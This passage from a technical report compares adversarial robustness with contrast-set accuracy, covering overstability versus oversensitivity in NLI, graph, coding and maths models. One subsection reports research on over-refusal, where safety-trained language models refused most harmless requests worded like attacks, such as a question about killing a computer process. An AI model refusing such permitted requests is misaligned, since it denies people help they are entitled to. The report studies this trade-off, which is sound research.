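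At larger bounds, the conflict also lowers ordinary accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255. Standard adversarial training still teaches the network to call it a frog. Doubling the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced a network's accuracy on unedited photographs from 81.1% to 64.9%.

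### Synonyms and antonyms

Robust training for text also needs a rule for which edits the model should ignore, usually a list of synonyms. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training a model to ignore synonym swaps also makes it ignore antonym swaps. They call an edited input a fickle adversarial example if the edit changes the model's prediction but not the true label, and an obstinate one if it changes the true label but not the prediction.

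The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, natural language inference (the MNLI dataset) and deciding whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. The synonym attack could replace any number of words with words of similar meaning, while the antonym attack could replace only one word with its opposite. In one pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question, and BERT still predicted with 97.6% confidence that the questions were duplicates.

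The table gives results for RoBERTa on MNLI. The main robust training method, SAFER, replaces words in training sentences with random synonyms and keeps the original labels. A2T is another form of adversarial training, and the last row is a method that Chen and colleagues designed to reduce both errors. An attack's success rate is the percentage of items on which it finds an edit that makes the model fail, so lower is better.

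| Training | Accuracy on original items | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made RoBERTa much less sensitive to synonyms, but antonym attacks succeeded more often. Accuracy on the original items fell by only 1.5 points, so an ordinary test set would have revealed little of the change. BERT showed the same pattern. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 57.5% to 63.3%.

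The trade-off varied across methods and edits, though. A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa by 11 points and raised that of antonym attacks by only one. For BERT on the Quora questions, A2T lowered both rates. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, SAFER training produced a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

The antonym results also depend on labels that nobody checked. Chen and colleagues assume that an antonym changes the correct answer. They left out MNLI items labelled neutral because the assumption often fails there, but it can fail for other items too. In their own example, the first sentence praises the weather and suggests going out to have fun, and the second recommends outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" in the first sentence doesn't affect whether it entails the second, because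 the suggestion to go out remains. A model that keeps its prediction is right, but the attack counts as a success. Since SAFER makes models less likely to change their predictions in general, some of the increase in antonym attack success may be correct behaviour.

### Training on both kinds of edit

The balanced method in the table uses both synonyms and antonyms during training. For each sentence $x$, it makes one version with synonyms, $\tilde{x}_f$, and one with an antonym, $\tilde{x}_o$. It then compares the model's internal representations of the three sentences and adds this term to the usual loss:

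$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\right)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the margin by which the antonym version should be further from the original than the synonym version is. Suppose the synonym version is 0.1 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 from it. With a margin of 1, which worked best, the loss is $0.1 + 1 - 0.3 = 0.8$. Training can reduce the loss by moving the synonym version closer or the antonym version further away. In effect, the model learns a distance that better matches the labels for these particular edits.

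Compared with ordinary training, this method lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on RoBERTa from 55.9% to 33.0% and of synonym attacks from 30.9% to 27.5%. SAFER lowered the synonym rate further, to 10.0%. The improvement was more even for BERT, with antonym attack success falling from 57.5% to 34.3% and synonym attack success from 36.6% to 25.7%.

The model may have learned to react to antonyms without becoming better at noticing other changes in meaning, because training and testing used the same kind of antonym swap. The added loss also doesn't specify the correct label for the antonym version. The attack counts as a failure whenever the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is wrong, such as neutral when the swap has turned an entailment into a contradiction.

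Rauter and colleagues also ended up with a compromise when they trained a network on both kinds of edited digit. The table shows its accuracy on each kind.

| Training | Adversarial perturbations | Label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbations only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

At one point during the combined training, the network reached 87% and 76%, so a better compromise may be possible. However, the results fluctuated, and each figure comes from only about 100 images. The method also needed human labels for the edited digits. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on label-changing edits with the labels the program had assigned, its accuracy on normal digits dropped to 7.9%.

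People can't label every perturbed photograph during training, so Addepalli and colleagues used substitutes for human judgement. They penalized changes in a measure of visual similarity to generate perturbations that probably keep the label. For perturbations that might change the label, they relaxed the training target so that the network didn't have to give exactly the same prediction as for the original photograph. This improved on earlier methods at perturbation limits of both 8/255 and 16/255, but it relies on the similarity measure and the network's own predictions in place of human labels.

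### Is the trade-off inevitable?

One can test this properly only when the true label of every edited item is known. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) created artificial networks in which items of the same class are more likely to be linked. Because they chose the probabilities themselves, they could calculate the most likely class of any item after adding or removing links, and they used this as the oracle.

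The usual limits on the number of changed links were far too loose to keep an item's true class the same. In one setting, connecting an item to three items of the other class changed the most likely class of 46.8% of the test items. Every graph neural network that Gosch and colleagues tested kept its prediction after many such edits. For one common type of network, 30.3% of the measured robustness came from keeping its prediction after the true class had changed.

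The share fell to 20.9% when the model could also use the known labels of other items in the network to make predictions. Accuracy did not drop, and resistance to adversarial perturbations often improved.

They also prove that the conflict disappears for a newly added item if one defines robustness with the oracle, so that a model has to keep its prediction only until the true label changes. The optimal classifier then has the best possible accuracy and makes neither kind of error. This agrees with the two-feature example, where the classifier that used only $x_1$ classified everything correctly. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but doesn't give a way to find it when the oracle is unknown, as it is for photographs and text.

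### Refusals and other tests of newer models

The models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small classifiers. Recent work on language models has found a similar conflict over which requests to refuse. A model should still refuse a harmful request that somebody has reworded to disguise it, but it should answer if somebody changes "How do I kill a person?" to "How do I kill a process?", which is a question about computers. If it refuses the process question too, it has made an overstability error.

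In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on difficult harmful requests. Only 2% to 3% of attacks on it still succeeded, but it refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests worded like attacks. As with the digits, training on both kinds of example gave a compromise. When the researchers added an equal number of such harmless requests to the training data, refusals of them fell to between 30% and 51%, but attack success rose to between 5% and 8%.

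*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same problem in a small Qwen model. Standard safety training made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also made it much less willing to answer harmless ones that looked harmful. Contrastive training, which teaches the model to separate the two, kept that willingness high. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the problem to surface cues that harmful and harmless requests share, much as a sentence and its antonym version share most of their words.

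These results resemble the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found, but they do not test it directly, because they compare separate collections of harmful and harmless requests. A model that became more cautious about everything would produce similar figures, even if its boundary near any particular request had not become less accurate.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether robustness training has made a model more likely to ignore label-changing edits. SAFER left BERT's accuracy on MNLI almost unchanged, at 83.8% instead of 84.0%, while antonym attacks succeeded more often. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) studies guard models, which judge whether a text is safe. Training them to give the same verdict on paraphrases made them more consistent and also more accurate on test data, but the gain in accuracy does not rule out the trade-off.

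In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a more telling test, measuring separately how models respond to edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair according to whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, a man and a woman who ask for help with a cover letter should get equally good advice, but their questions about cancer screening may need different answers.

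Researchers trained the model to treat paired prompts alike only where the difference between them was irrelevant, and they compared the quality of the answers rather than their wording. Unwanted differences shrank, and the model still adapted its answers when the information mattered. The argument about misaligned distances doesn't apply to this training, because it doesn't use a distance to decide which edits the model should ignore. However, a person, or a program following experts' rules, has to label whether the difference in each pair is relevant.

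## What a lower score on a contrast set shows

A model that gets a contrast-set item wrong has usually responded too little to an edit, whereas an adversarial perturbation succeeds because the model responds too much. For tasks with two labels, this difference follows from the definitions.

### The two-label proof

Take a pivot $x$ and an edit $x'$ that changes the correct label. Suppose the model $f$ is right about the pivot and wrong about the edit:

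$$f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x')$$

Both $f(x')$ and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ differ from $\mathcal{O}(x')$. With only two labels, they must be equal, so $f(x') = \mathcal{O}(x) = f(x)$. The prediction has not changed, so the error is overstability.

An adversarial perturbation $x^*$ of the same pivot keeps the correct label, so $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x) = f(x)$. If the model gets $x^*$ wrong, its prediction must have changed, so $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$. This holds for any number of labels.

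The proof doesn't cover pivots that the model gets wrong. If the model gets both the pivot and the edit wrong, its prediction changes, but in the wrong direction.

The proof also doesn't cover edits that keep the label the same, which some contrast sets include. In MATRES, 49% of the edits changed the order in which the text mentions two events, which doesn't necessarily change the label. Gardner and colleagues report 66.5% accuracy on these edits, compared with 73.2% on the original items, and some of that drop may be due to oversensitivity.

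### More than two labels

When a task has three labels, an edited item has two wrong labels, and only one of them is the pivot's. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the premises of SNLI items. In one item, a little girl is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. As in the lecture-hall example, a model could change its prediction after the edit and still be wrong, here by moving from contradiction to neutral. This error is neither overstability nor an adversarial failure, because both the prediction and the correct label changed.

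Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes and tested a RoBERTa model on them. The model was right on 90% of the edits from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those from neutral to entailment. For the other four changes, accuracy was between 76% and 78%. One cannot tell from the 42% figure alone how many of the wrong answers were "neutral", the old label, and how many were "contradiction".

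A lower score proves least when answers are open-ended, because almost any wrong answer can differ from the original answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small edits that changed the answers to competition mathematics problems. When the edits required a harder method, most of the 18 models repeated the original problem's answer in fewer than 10% of their errors.

To tell whether a model has kept its old answer, researchers need to record what it predicted as well as whether it was right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) does this for logic problems. A program changed one logical operator at a time, such as "or" to "and", and a solver determined whether the correct answer had changed. A language model then revised the English sentence to match. The table gives results for four of the seven models on FOLIO, where a conclusion can be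 true, false or uncertain.

| Model | Change in accuracy, label-keeping edits | Change in accuracy, label-changing edits | Old answer given after a label-changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |

Qwen lost about as much accuracy as the larger Gemma model but gave the old answer much less often. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that Qwen mostly had trouble with the reasoning. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a sample of about 69 edited problems, so small differences between models mean little.

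### Averages and worst cases

A contrast set and an adversarial test also combine their results differently. Accuracy on the edited items of a contrast set is an average over the $M$ edits that somebody chose to write:

$$\text{contrast accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[f(x'_j) = y'_j]$$

Each prediction is compared with $y'_j$, the correct label of the edited item. Robust accuracy instead depends on the worst edit within the size limit and uses the pivot's label for every edit.

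Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, show that pivots with the same worst-case score can have very different error rates around them. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the inputs around one pivot and on 1% of those around another. Both pivots count as errors in robust accuracy. But if someone tried 20 random edits of the first pivot, the model would get all of them right about 82% of the time, while it would get almost any edit of the second wrong.

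Han and colleagues propose measuring the share of nearby inputs on which the prediction stays the same. They consider this more useful than the worst case for understanding and debugging a model, but consider the worst case more important for security. However, a model that never changes its prediction gets the highest score on their measure, so it is still a robustness test rather than a contrast set.

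Contrast consistency is stricter than average accuracy because one error makes the whole set count as a failure, but it is less strict than a worst-case test because each set includes only a few of the possible edits.

### One hundred pairs

An invented example shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Each of 100 film reviews is paired with a rewrite that reverses its sentiment, and two models each label 90 of the original reviews correctly. Model A never changes its label when a review is edited, while Model B switches its label after any edit. A program also searches for synonym swaps that keep the sentiment but change a model's prediction.

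| | Model A, ignores every edit | Model B, reacts to every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews right | 90 | 90 |
| Rewrites right | 10 | 90 |
| Both versions right | 0 | 90 |
| Reviews still right after the worst synonym swap | 90 | 0 |

Model A classifies a rewrite correctly only when it misclassified the original. Its accuracy falls by 80 points on the contrast set, yet no synonym swap can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Model B does very well on the contrast set, but replacing "film" with "movie" reverses its prediction.

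B therefore scores higher than A on the contrast set but lower on the adversarial test. Real models are less extreme, and the two tests need not rank them in opposite orders. A model that followed the sentiment of each review would do well on both tests.

### What two accuracies leave open

Published results sometimes include only the accuracy on the pivots, $a$, and on the edits, $b$. With one edit per pivot, the consistency $c$ can lie anywhere between the larger of 0 and $a + b - 1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. It cannot be below $a + b - 1$ because the share of pairs with at least one right answer, $a + b - c$, cannot exceed 1.

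If there are only two labels and the edit changes the correct one, the model's prediction stays the same exactly when it gets only one of the two versions right. The share of unchanged predictions is therefore $a + b - 2c$, so calculating it requires $c$.

The PERSPECTRUM results show how much this matters. In this dataset, a model judges whether an argument is for or against a claim. The contrast set has 217 pairs, each made by negating the claim. For example, "Should we live in space?" becomes "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" Gardner and colleagues' percentages correspond to correct answers on 196 pivots (the original examples), 186 edited examples, and both examples in 171 pairs. The table compares these results with the two extremes possible at the same accuracies, assuming that every negated claim reversed the label.

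| Number of pairs | Lowest possible consistency | Actual result | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 165 | 171 | 186 |
| Only the pivot right | 31 | 25 | 10 |
| Only the edit right | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Prediction unchanged | 52 | 40 | 10 |

The model made 31 errors on the edited items. For 25 of them, it had answered the pivot correctly, so by the proof it gave both items the same answer. From the two accuracies alone, we would know only that this number was between 10 and 31.

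For open-ended answers, these paired counts are still not enough, because they do not distinguish the old answer from a new wrong one. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to work out the new rule from examples. If "+" means multiplication, the answer to 123 + 10 is 1,230, and a model that answers 133 has used ordinary arithmetic. But 2 + 2 is 4 under either rule, so answering it correctly does not show that the model followed the new one.

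About a fifth of the questions had the same answer under both rules. Without examples, most models scored close to 20% on the full test, but none scored above 0.4% once O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. When given only a few examples, models often went back to ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, they made more new errors in applying the unfamiliar rule.

### Other reasons for a drop

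A model may keep its old answer for a reason other than missing the change in meaning, such as the edited items being harder. The 2020 human baseline makes this unlikely for film reviews, but less so for Quoref. People and models can also find different things difficult, so a human baseline can't settle whether the edited items are harder for models.

A better control is a second edit that changes the answer without making the item harder. Huang and colleagues had experts write two edits of each of 279 problems, both close to the original wording. In each pair, the original method still solved one problem, but the other needed a harder method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the edits that kept the method, and 78.5% on the edits that needed a harder one. Changing the answer did not lower its score, so the drop came from the need for a different method.

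A model may then err because it lacks the harder method or because it fails to notice that it needs one. One original problem asks for the probability that three presenters chosen at random from ten people at a round table are sitting next to each other. The answer is 1/12. The edit also requires the second presenter to sit between the first and third, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's errors came from relying on the original problem in some way.

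Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If an edit fails to change the correct answer, as with some of the antonym swaps, a model that rightly keeps its answer appears overstable. This failure is common when language models write the edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to alter clinical cases just enough to change the correct answer, but in 385 of 900 attempts it stayed the same. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that models often just add a word such as "not", which can leave the label unchanged or unclear.

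The control is to have someone label the edited items without seeing the intended answer. Srikanth and Rudinger did this and found an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But people can make the same mistake as the writer of the edit. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports that human judges thought every edit in a set of SNLI items had changed the label, and suggests that inserted keywords had influenced them. For logic problems, a solver avoids this difficulty, though translating back into English can still introduce errors.

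Awkward wording might also lower a score. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) roughly measures fluency by comparing how well a language model predicts a text's words before and after an edit. It measures the size of an edit as the smallest number of words one must add, delete or replace to make it. Researchers could use both measures to match each label-changing edit with a label-keeping edit of similar size and fluency. If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of edit, the cause may be awkward wording or the mere presence of an edit.

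Thatikonda and colleagues' label-keeping edits come close to this control, because the same program and language model produced both these and the label-changing edits. On FOLIO, the label-keeping edits barely lowered the scores of any of the four models in the table, so clumsy sentences are unlikely to explain losses of more than 20 points.

The control edits need checking too. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), three reviewers compared 420 altered French inputs with the originals and rejected any with a change that mattered to the task. All three agreed on 98.3% of the inputs. Language models can do some of this checking. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two model judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended label, but they also rejected half of the edits that people's labels confirmed. Some of those rejections were for poor fluency or other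 changes in meaning.

An edit can also move an item to an unfamiliar topic or style. A model trained on captions of everyday scenes might do badly on the Sahara premise because deserts are rare in its training data. One could test this with a premise in which the girl walks her ox through the Sahara. The setting matches the edited premise, but the hypothesis that she is riding is still false, so the label stays at contradiction. If the model fails on this version too, the new setting may be the problem.

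A model may respond to particular words in an edit rather than to its meaning. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 61.2% of SNLI items containing a pair of antonyms were contradictions, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. A model that has learned this pattern could get an edit right just because it introduces an antonym, which would raise its contrast-set score. It could also get an edit wrong, lowering its score, if the antonym appears in a sentence that the premise entails.

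One control is to make an edit that uses the same words but keeps the label. Another is to run a simple model that uses only which words and short phrases occur. Srikanth and Rudinger's simple model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items, while RoBERTa averaged about 73%. RoBERTa must therefore have used more than the presence of these words and phrases. The comparison favours RoBERTa somewhat, though, because the researchers picked many of the original items for having been labelled correctly by the simple model.

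RoBERTa's result also shows that a model can score lower on a contrast set and still use the edited part. Its accuracy was about 18 points below its 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, but its answers still followed most of the changes to the premise.

### If robustness means being right everywhere nearby

Some researchers define robustness so that both errors count against it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two tests for an input $x$. Let $B_\rho(x)$ be the set of all inputs within a distance $\rho$ of it. A model fails at $x$ if

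$$\text{constant in the ball:} \quad f(z) \neq \mathcal{O}(x) \ \text{ for some } z \in B_\rho(x)$$

$$\text{exact in the ball:} \quad f(z) \neq \mathcal{O}(z) \ \text{ for some } z \in B_\rho(x)$$

The usual robust error is the "constant" version, which compares the model's prediction on every nearby input with the original input's label. The "exact" version compares each prediction with the correct label for that nearby input. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) similarly distinguishes measures based on "prediction change" from those based on the "error region".

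Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version, because a perfect classifier can fail the constant one. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the correct answer, so even when $\rho$ allows only one change, a classifier that is always right fails the constant test on every string, although it passes the exact test on all of them.

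Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Under the standard definition of robustness, the true labelling is not optimally robust. They propose comparing a model with the true label probabilities at each nearby point, and argue that the standard definition is one source of the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy.

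This is a reasonable use of "robust", because people who rely on a classifier want it to be right, and a prediction that stays the same after the correct answer has changed does not help them. In this sense, an error on a contrast-set item within distance $\rho$ of its pivot proves that the model is not robust there.

The disadvantage is that every nearby input needs a correct label. If no edit within the distance changes the label, the two tests are identical. Tramèr and colleagues point out that invariance-based examples can then exist only at larger distances.

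But the exact test does not show which error a model made. If the allowed distance includes both the rewrites and the synonym swaps, models A and B in the film-review example both score zero, although they have opposite faults. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a related case where one input fails both tests because of two different neighbours.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) combines the errors in a similar way. It takes problems that a model always solves and finds the largest drop in accuracy across seven kinds of rewrite. Six keep the answer the same, and the seventh adds a contradictory premise, so the correct response is that no solution exists. The paper applies the label "spurious" when accuracy drops by at least 25 points on any kind. The label alone does not show whether the model was misled by a rewrite that keeps the answer or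 missed the contradiction.

### Choosing a remedy

The direction of the error matters most when someone tries to fix the model. Training on perturbations that keep the label makes a model less sensitive to edits. This may help a model like B, but it does not help one like A, and in several experiments it made models more likely to miss edits that change the label.

If a model keeps its old answer when a small edit changes the label, it needs training examples with such edits. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to test whether adding them is likely to help. Researchers train the model further on a small number of items from the difficult test, then measure it again on both that test and the original one. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still does badly on the difficult items, the model itself may be unable to learn what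 they require.

Training on altered items sometimes lowers the score on the original test, which suggests that patterns that help on one dataset hurt on the other. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports this for a RoBERTa model that judged statements about tables. Training on items with altered facts improved its accuracy on such items but lowered it on the original tests. The researchers suspected that the model had been using shortcuts that worked on only one of the two kinds of data.

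Showing a model the pivot and its solution can also cause new errors. Huang and colleagues tried this on the problems that needed a harder method. For the large closed models, it corrected 24% to 40% of the answers they had originally got wrong, but it also turned right answers wrong, and these new errors numbered 18% to 40% of the original ones. Most models gained less than five points overall, because the worked solution provided useful mathematics but also sometimes led them to apply the old method where it no longer worked.

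## Tests that apply both kinds of edit to the same items

To measure oversensitivity and overstability in one test, researchers can give each item two edits, one that keeps the correct answer and one that changes it. Suppose a model gets $N$ pivots right, and each pivot $x_i$ has a label-keeping edit $k_i$ and a label-changing edit $c_i$. The two error rates are

$$\text{oversensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(k_i) \neq f(x_i)], \qquad \text{overstability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(c_i) = f(x_i)]$$

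Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between them. In the film-review example, model A ignores every edit, so its oversensitivity is 0% and its overstability is 100%. Model B reacts to every edit and has the opposite rates. A model that chose a label at random for each edited review would score 50% on both, so all three models would have the same average of 50%.

Using the same pivots for both edits keeps the topic, length and difficulty of the original constant. The two edits may still differ in size, fluency or difficulty, so researchers still need the controls for those differences. When there are more than two possible answers, a model may change its answer after a label-changing edit and still be wrong, and researchers should count these cases separately. If a language model samples its answers, researchers should also repeat the unedited prompt to measure how often the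 answer changes without an edit.

### CheckList and its two kinds of edit

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems that is an early template for this design. Its invariance tests apply label-preserving edits, which should leave the prediction unchanged. Its directional expectation tests apply edits that should change the prediction in a certain way, for example to a particular label. CheckList also has minimum functionality tests, which each use a small set of labelled examples to check one ability, without edits.

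The idea of testing with edits comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. Engineers use it when they don't know a program's correct output but know how two outputs should be related. For example, engineers may not know how many results a search engine should return for "hotels in Paris", but adding a price limit should not increase the number.

CheckList's edit-based tests can use unlabelled text because they compare a model's predictions with each other. A model can therefore pass an invariance test by making the same wrong prediction before and after the edit.

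A model can also do badly on both kinds of test. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, studied neural networks that score school essays. They could delete 40% of the words from essays, leaving the text ungrammatical, and change one network's scores by less than 1%. But adding three chosen words to a 350-word essay could move the predicted score by half the scale. The networks relied on a few words and largely ignored their context, which explains both errors.

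Singla and colleagues define the errors by the size of the edit, whereas this report defines them by whether the correct answer changes. The definitions agree here only if a grader would lower an essay's score when 40% of its words are missing but would not change it when three words are added.

### Fifty programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova tested whether language models ignore unimportant edits to programming problems and respond to important ones. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and edited each one in three ways, with up to ten successive edits of each type:

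- Deletion removed more and more of the problem's text.
- A flip replaced a single important word, such as "max" with "min".
- Jargon replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "graphemes".

Ismailov and Asanova ran each test with the original function name and again with the name replaced by "solved". The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three reasoning models from the same companies. Together they wrote 11,853 programs, which Ismailov and Asanova ran against the tests for the unedited problems. The table shows how many still passed.

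| Edit | Original function name | Neutral function name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flipped word | 46% | 34% |

The paper concludes that models are too tolerant of missing text, since 85% of programs passed after 90% of the prompt was removed, and too insensitive to changes in meaning, since only 54% of programs reacted to a flipped word. Both figures come from the three models without extended reasoning, because the reasoning models ran only on jargon and flips with the neutral function name. In those conditions, the reasoning models passed the original tests slightly more often than the others, but the difference for flips was not statistically significant.

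The amount of deleted text is uncertain because the abstract describes deleting 10% of the prompt at each step, but the method section describes deleting 10% of what remains. In the second case, ten steps would leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the text. The flip figure also combines prompts with one changed word and prompts with many. By the tenth flip, fewer than 30% of programs passed for most of the models without extended reasoning.

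A larger problem is that the experiment has no tests for the edited problems. A program that fails the original tests counts as having adapted, even if it crashes when a flipped word changes the task to finding the smallest value. Between 8% and 15% of the programs failed before any edit. If the same share would have failed anyway, the flips account for only 39 to 46 of the 54 percentage points, and some of the programs that failed because of the flips may have been wrong for the new problem too.

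A pass can also be correct. In an example from Ismailov and Asanova, a problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. Changing "characters" to "graphemes" (written units, such as an accented letter) doesn't change the number of segments, so the original program still works. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips and the jargon with instructions to make the original tests fail, but nobody checked whether they did.

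Running every program against two sets of tests, one for each version of the problem, would separate these cases.

| | Passes the edited problem's tests | Fails the edited problem's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the original tests** | The tests do not distinguish the two problems | The model kept the old solution |
| **Fails the original tests** | The model adapted correctly | The program is broken or solves neither problem |

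The published pass rates combine the two outcomes in each row, so the 54% is an upper bound on the share of programs that failed the original tests because the model had adapted correctly.

The function name creates another difficulty. If a function is called "maxProfit" and the edited text asks for the minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and following the name is not clearly a mistake. More programs failed the original tests when the name was neutral, which is consistent with models using the original name to recognize the familiar problem. For deletion edits, though, the same result would be expected from a competent programmer, who could recover a well-known task from its name but not from a few scattered words.

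### Two edits of one mathematics problem

Huang and colleagues made a simple edit and a hard edit to each of 279 problems, which were among the hardest in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Both edits changed the answer, but only the hard edit required a new method. A simple edit often changed only a number, while a hard edit might raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number so large that checking every case was no longer practical.

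In this test, a model should keep its method after the simple edit and change it after the hard one. Neither edit measures oversensitivity as defined above, because the correct answer always changes. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
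| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits show that o1-mini had not just memorized the original answers, but Llama 3.1 8B may have memorized some of them. On problems from MATH's public training data, its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 35.4% after a simple edit, while on problems from the test data it rose from 24.4% to 26.1%.

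Results on the hard edits are more difficult to interpret because these edits are designed to make the problems harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard problems whose original or simple version the model had solved, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reliance on the original problem.

These estimates are imprecise, since eight errors out of 20 are compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%. If the true share is 40%, o1-mini made about 24 of its 60 errors on the hard edits by reusing the old method. The model solved 46 fewer hard versions than simple ones, so reuse would account for roughly half of that difference and ordinary difficulty for the rest.

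The two causes can also occur together. A model that can't find the harder method may use the old one instead. The wrong solution then looks like reuse, although the model would have failed anyway. Huang and colleagues say that these errors often appear alongside other mistakes.

Repeated trials give better evidence that some errors come from missing the edit. In one original problem, the task was to find all integers that satisfy an equation, and in its hard version, it was to find the smallest integer that satisfies a similar one. The correct answer to the hard version is 10. In 20 attempts, o1-mini was right 75% of the time, and every error was an answer of "10 and 13", so it could solve the equation but sometimes answered the original question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem about the three presenters in half of its 20 attempts, and only 30% of its errors came from ignoring their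 order.

The results also suggest that o1-mini was not simply recalling particular solutions. If it had been, the hard edits should have misled it more on problems from the public training data, which it was more likely to have seen, but it scored 79.3% on the edited versions of those problems and 77.4% on the edited versions of the others. It could still have learned a habit of using certain methods for certain kinds of problem.

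A more direct test would use new problems that need the same harder methods but don't resemble well-known ones. If a model solved these and failed the hard edits, the edits' resemblance to well-known problems would be the likely cause of the failures. If it failed both, the method would be too difficult for it. Difficulty alone can lower the scores of strong models. When *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on one set, though it stayed at 100% on another.

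Later scores on the hard edits are mostly for weaker models. The notes on Huang and colleagues' project page cover models up to early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wizwand's results tracker, *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* (2026), lists fine-tuned open models from February 2026, the best of which scored 56.3%. That is well below o1-mini's score and is little evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would do. Those models have almost no room to improve on unedited problems. In Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a now-archived leaderboard for problems of this type, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 96.4%.

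### Captions for a fixed image

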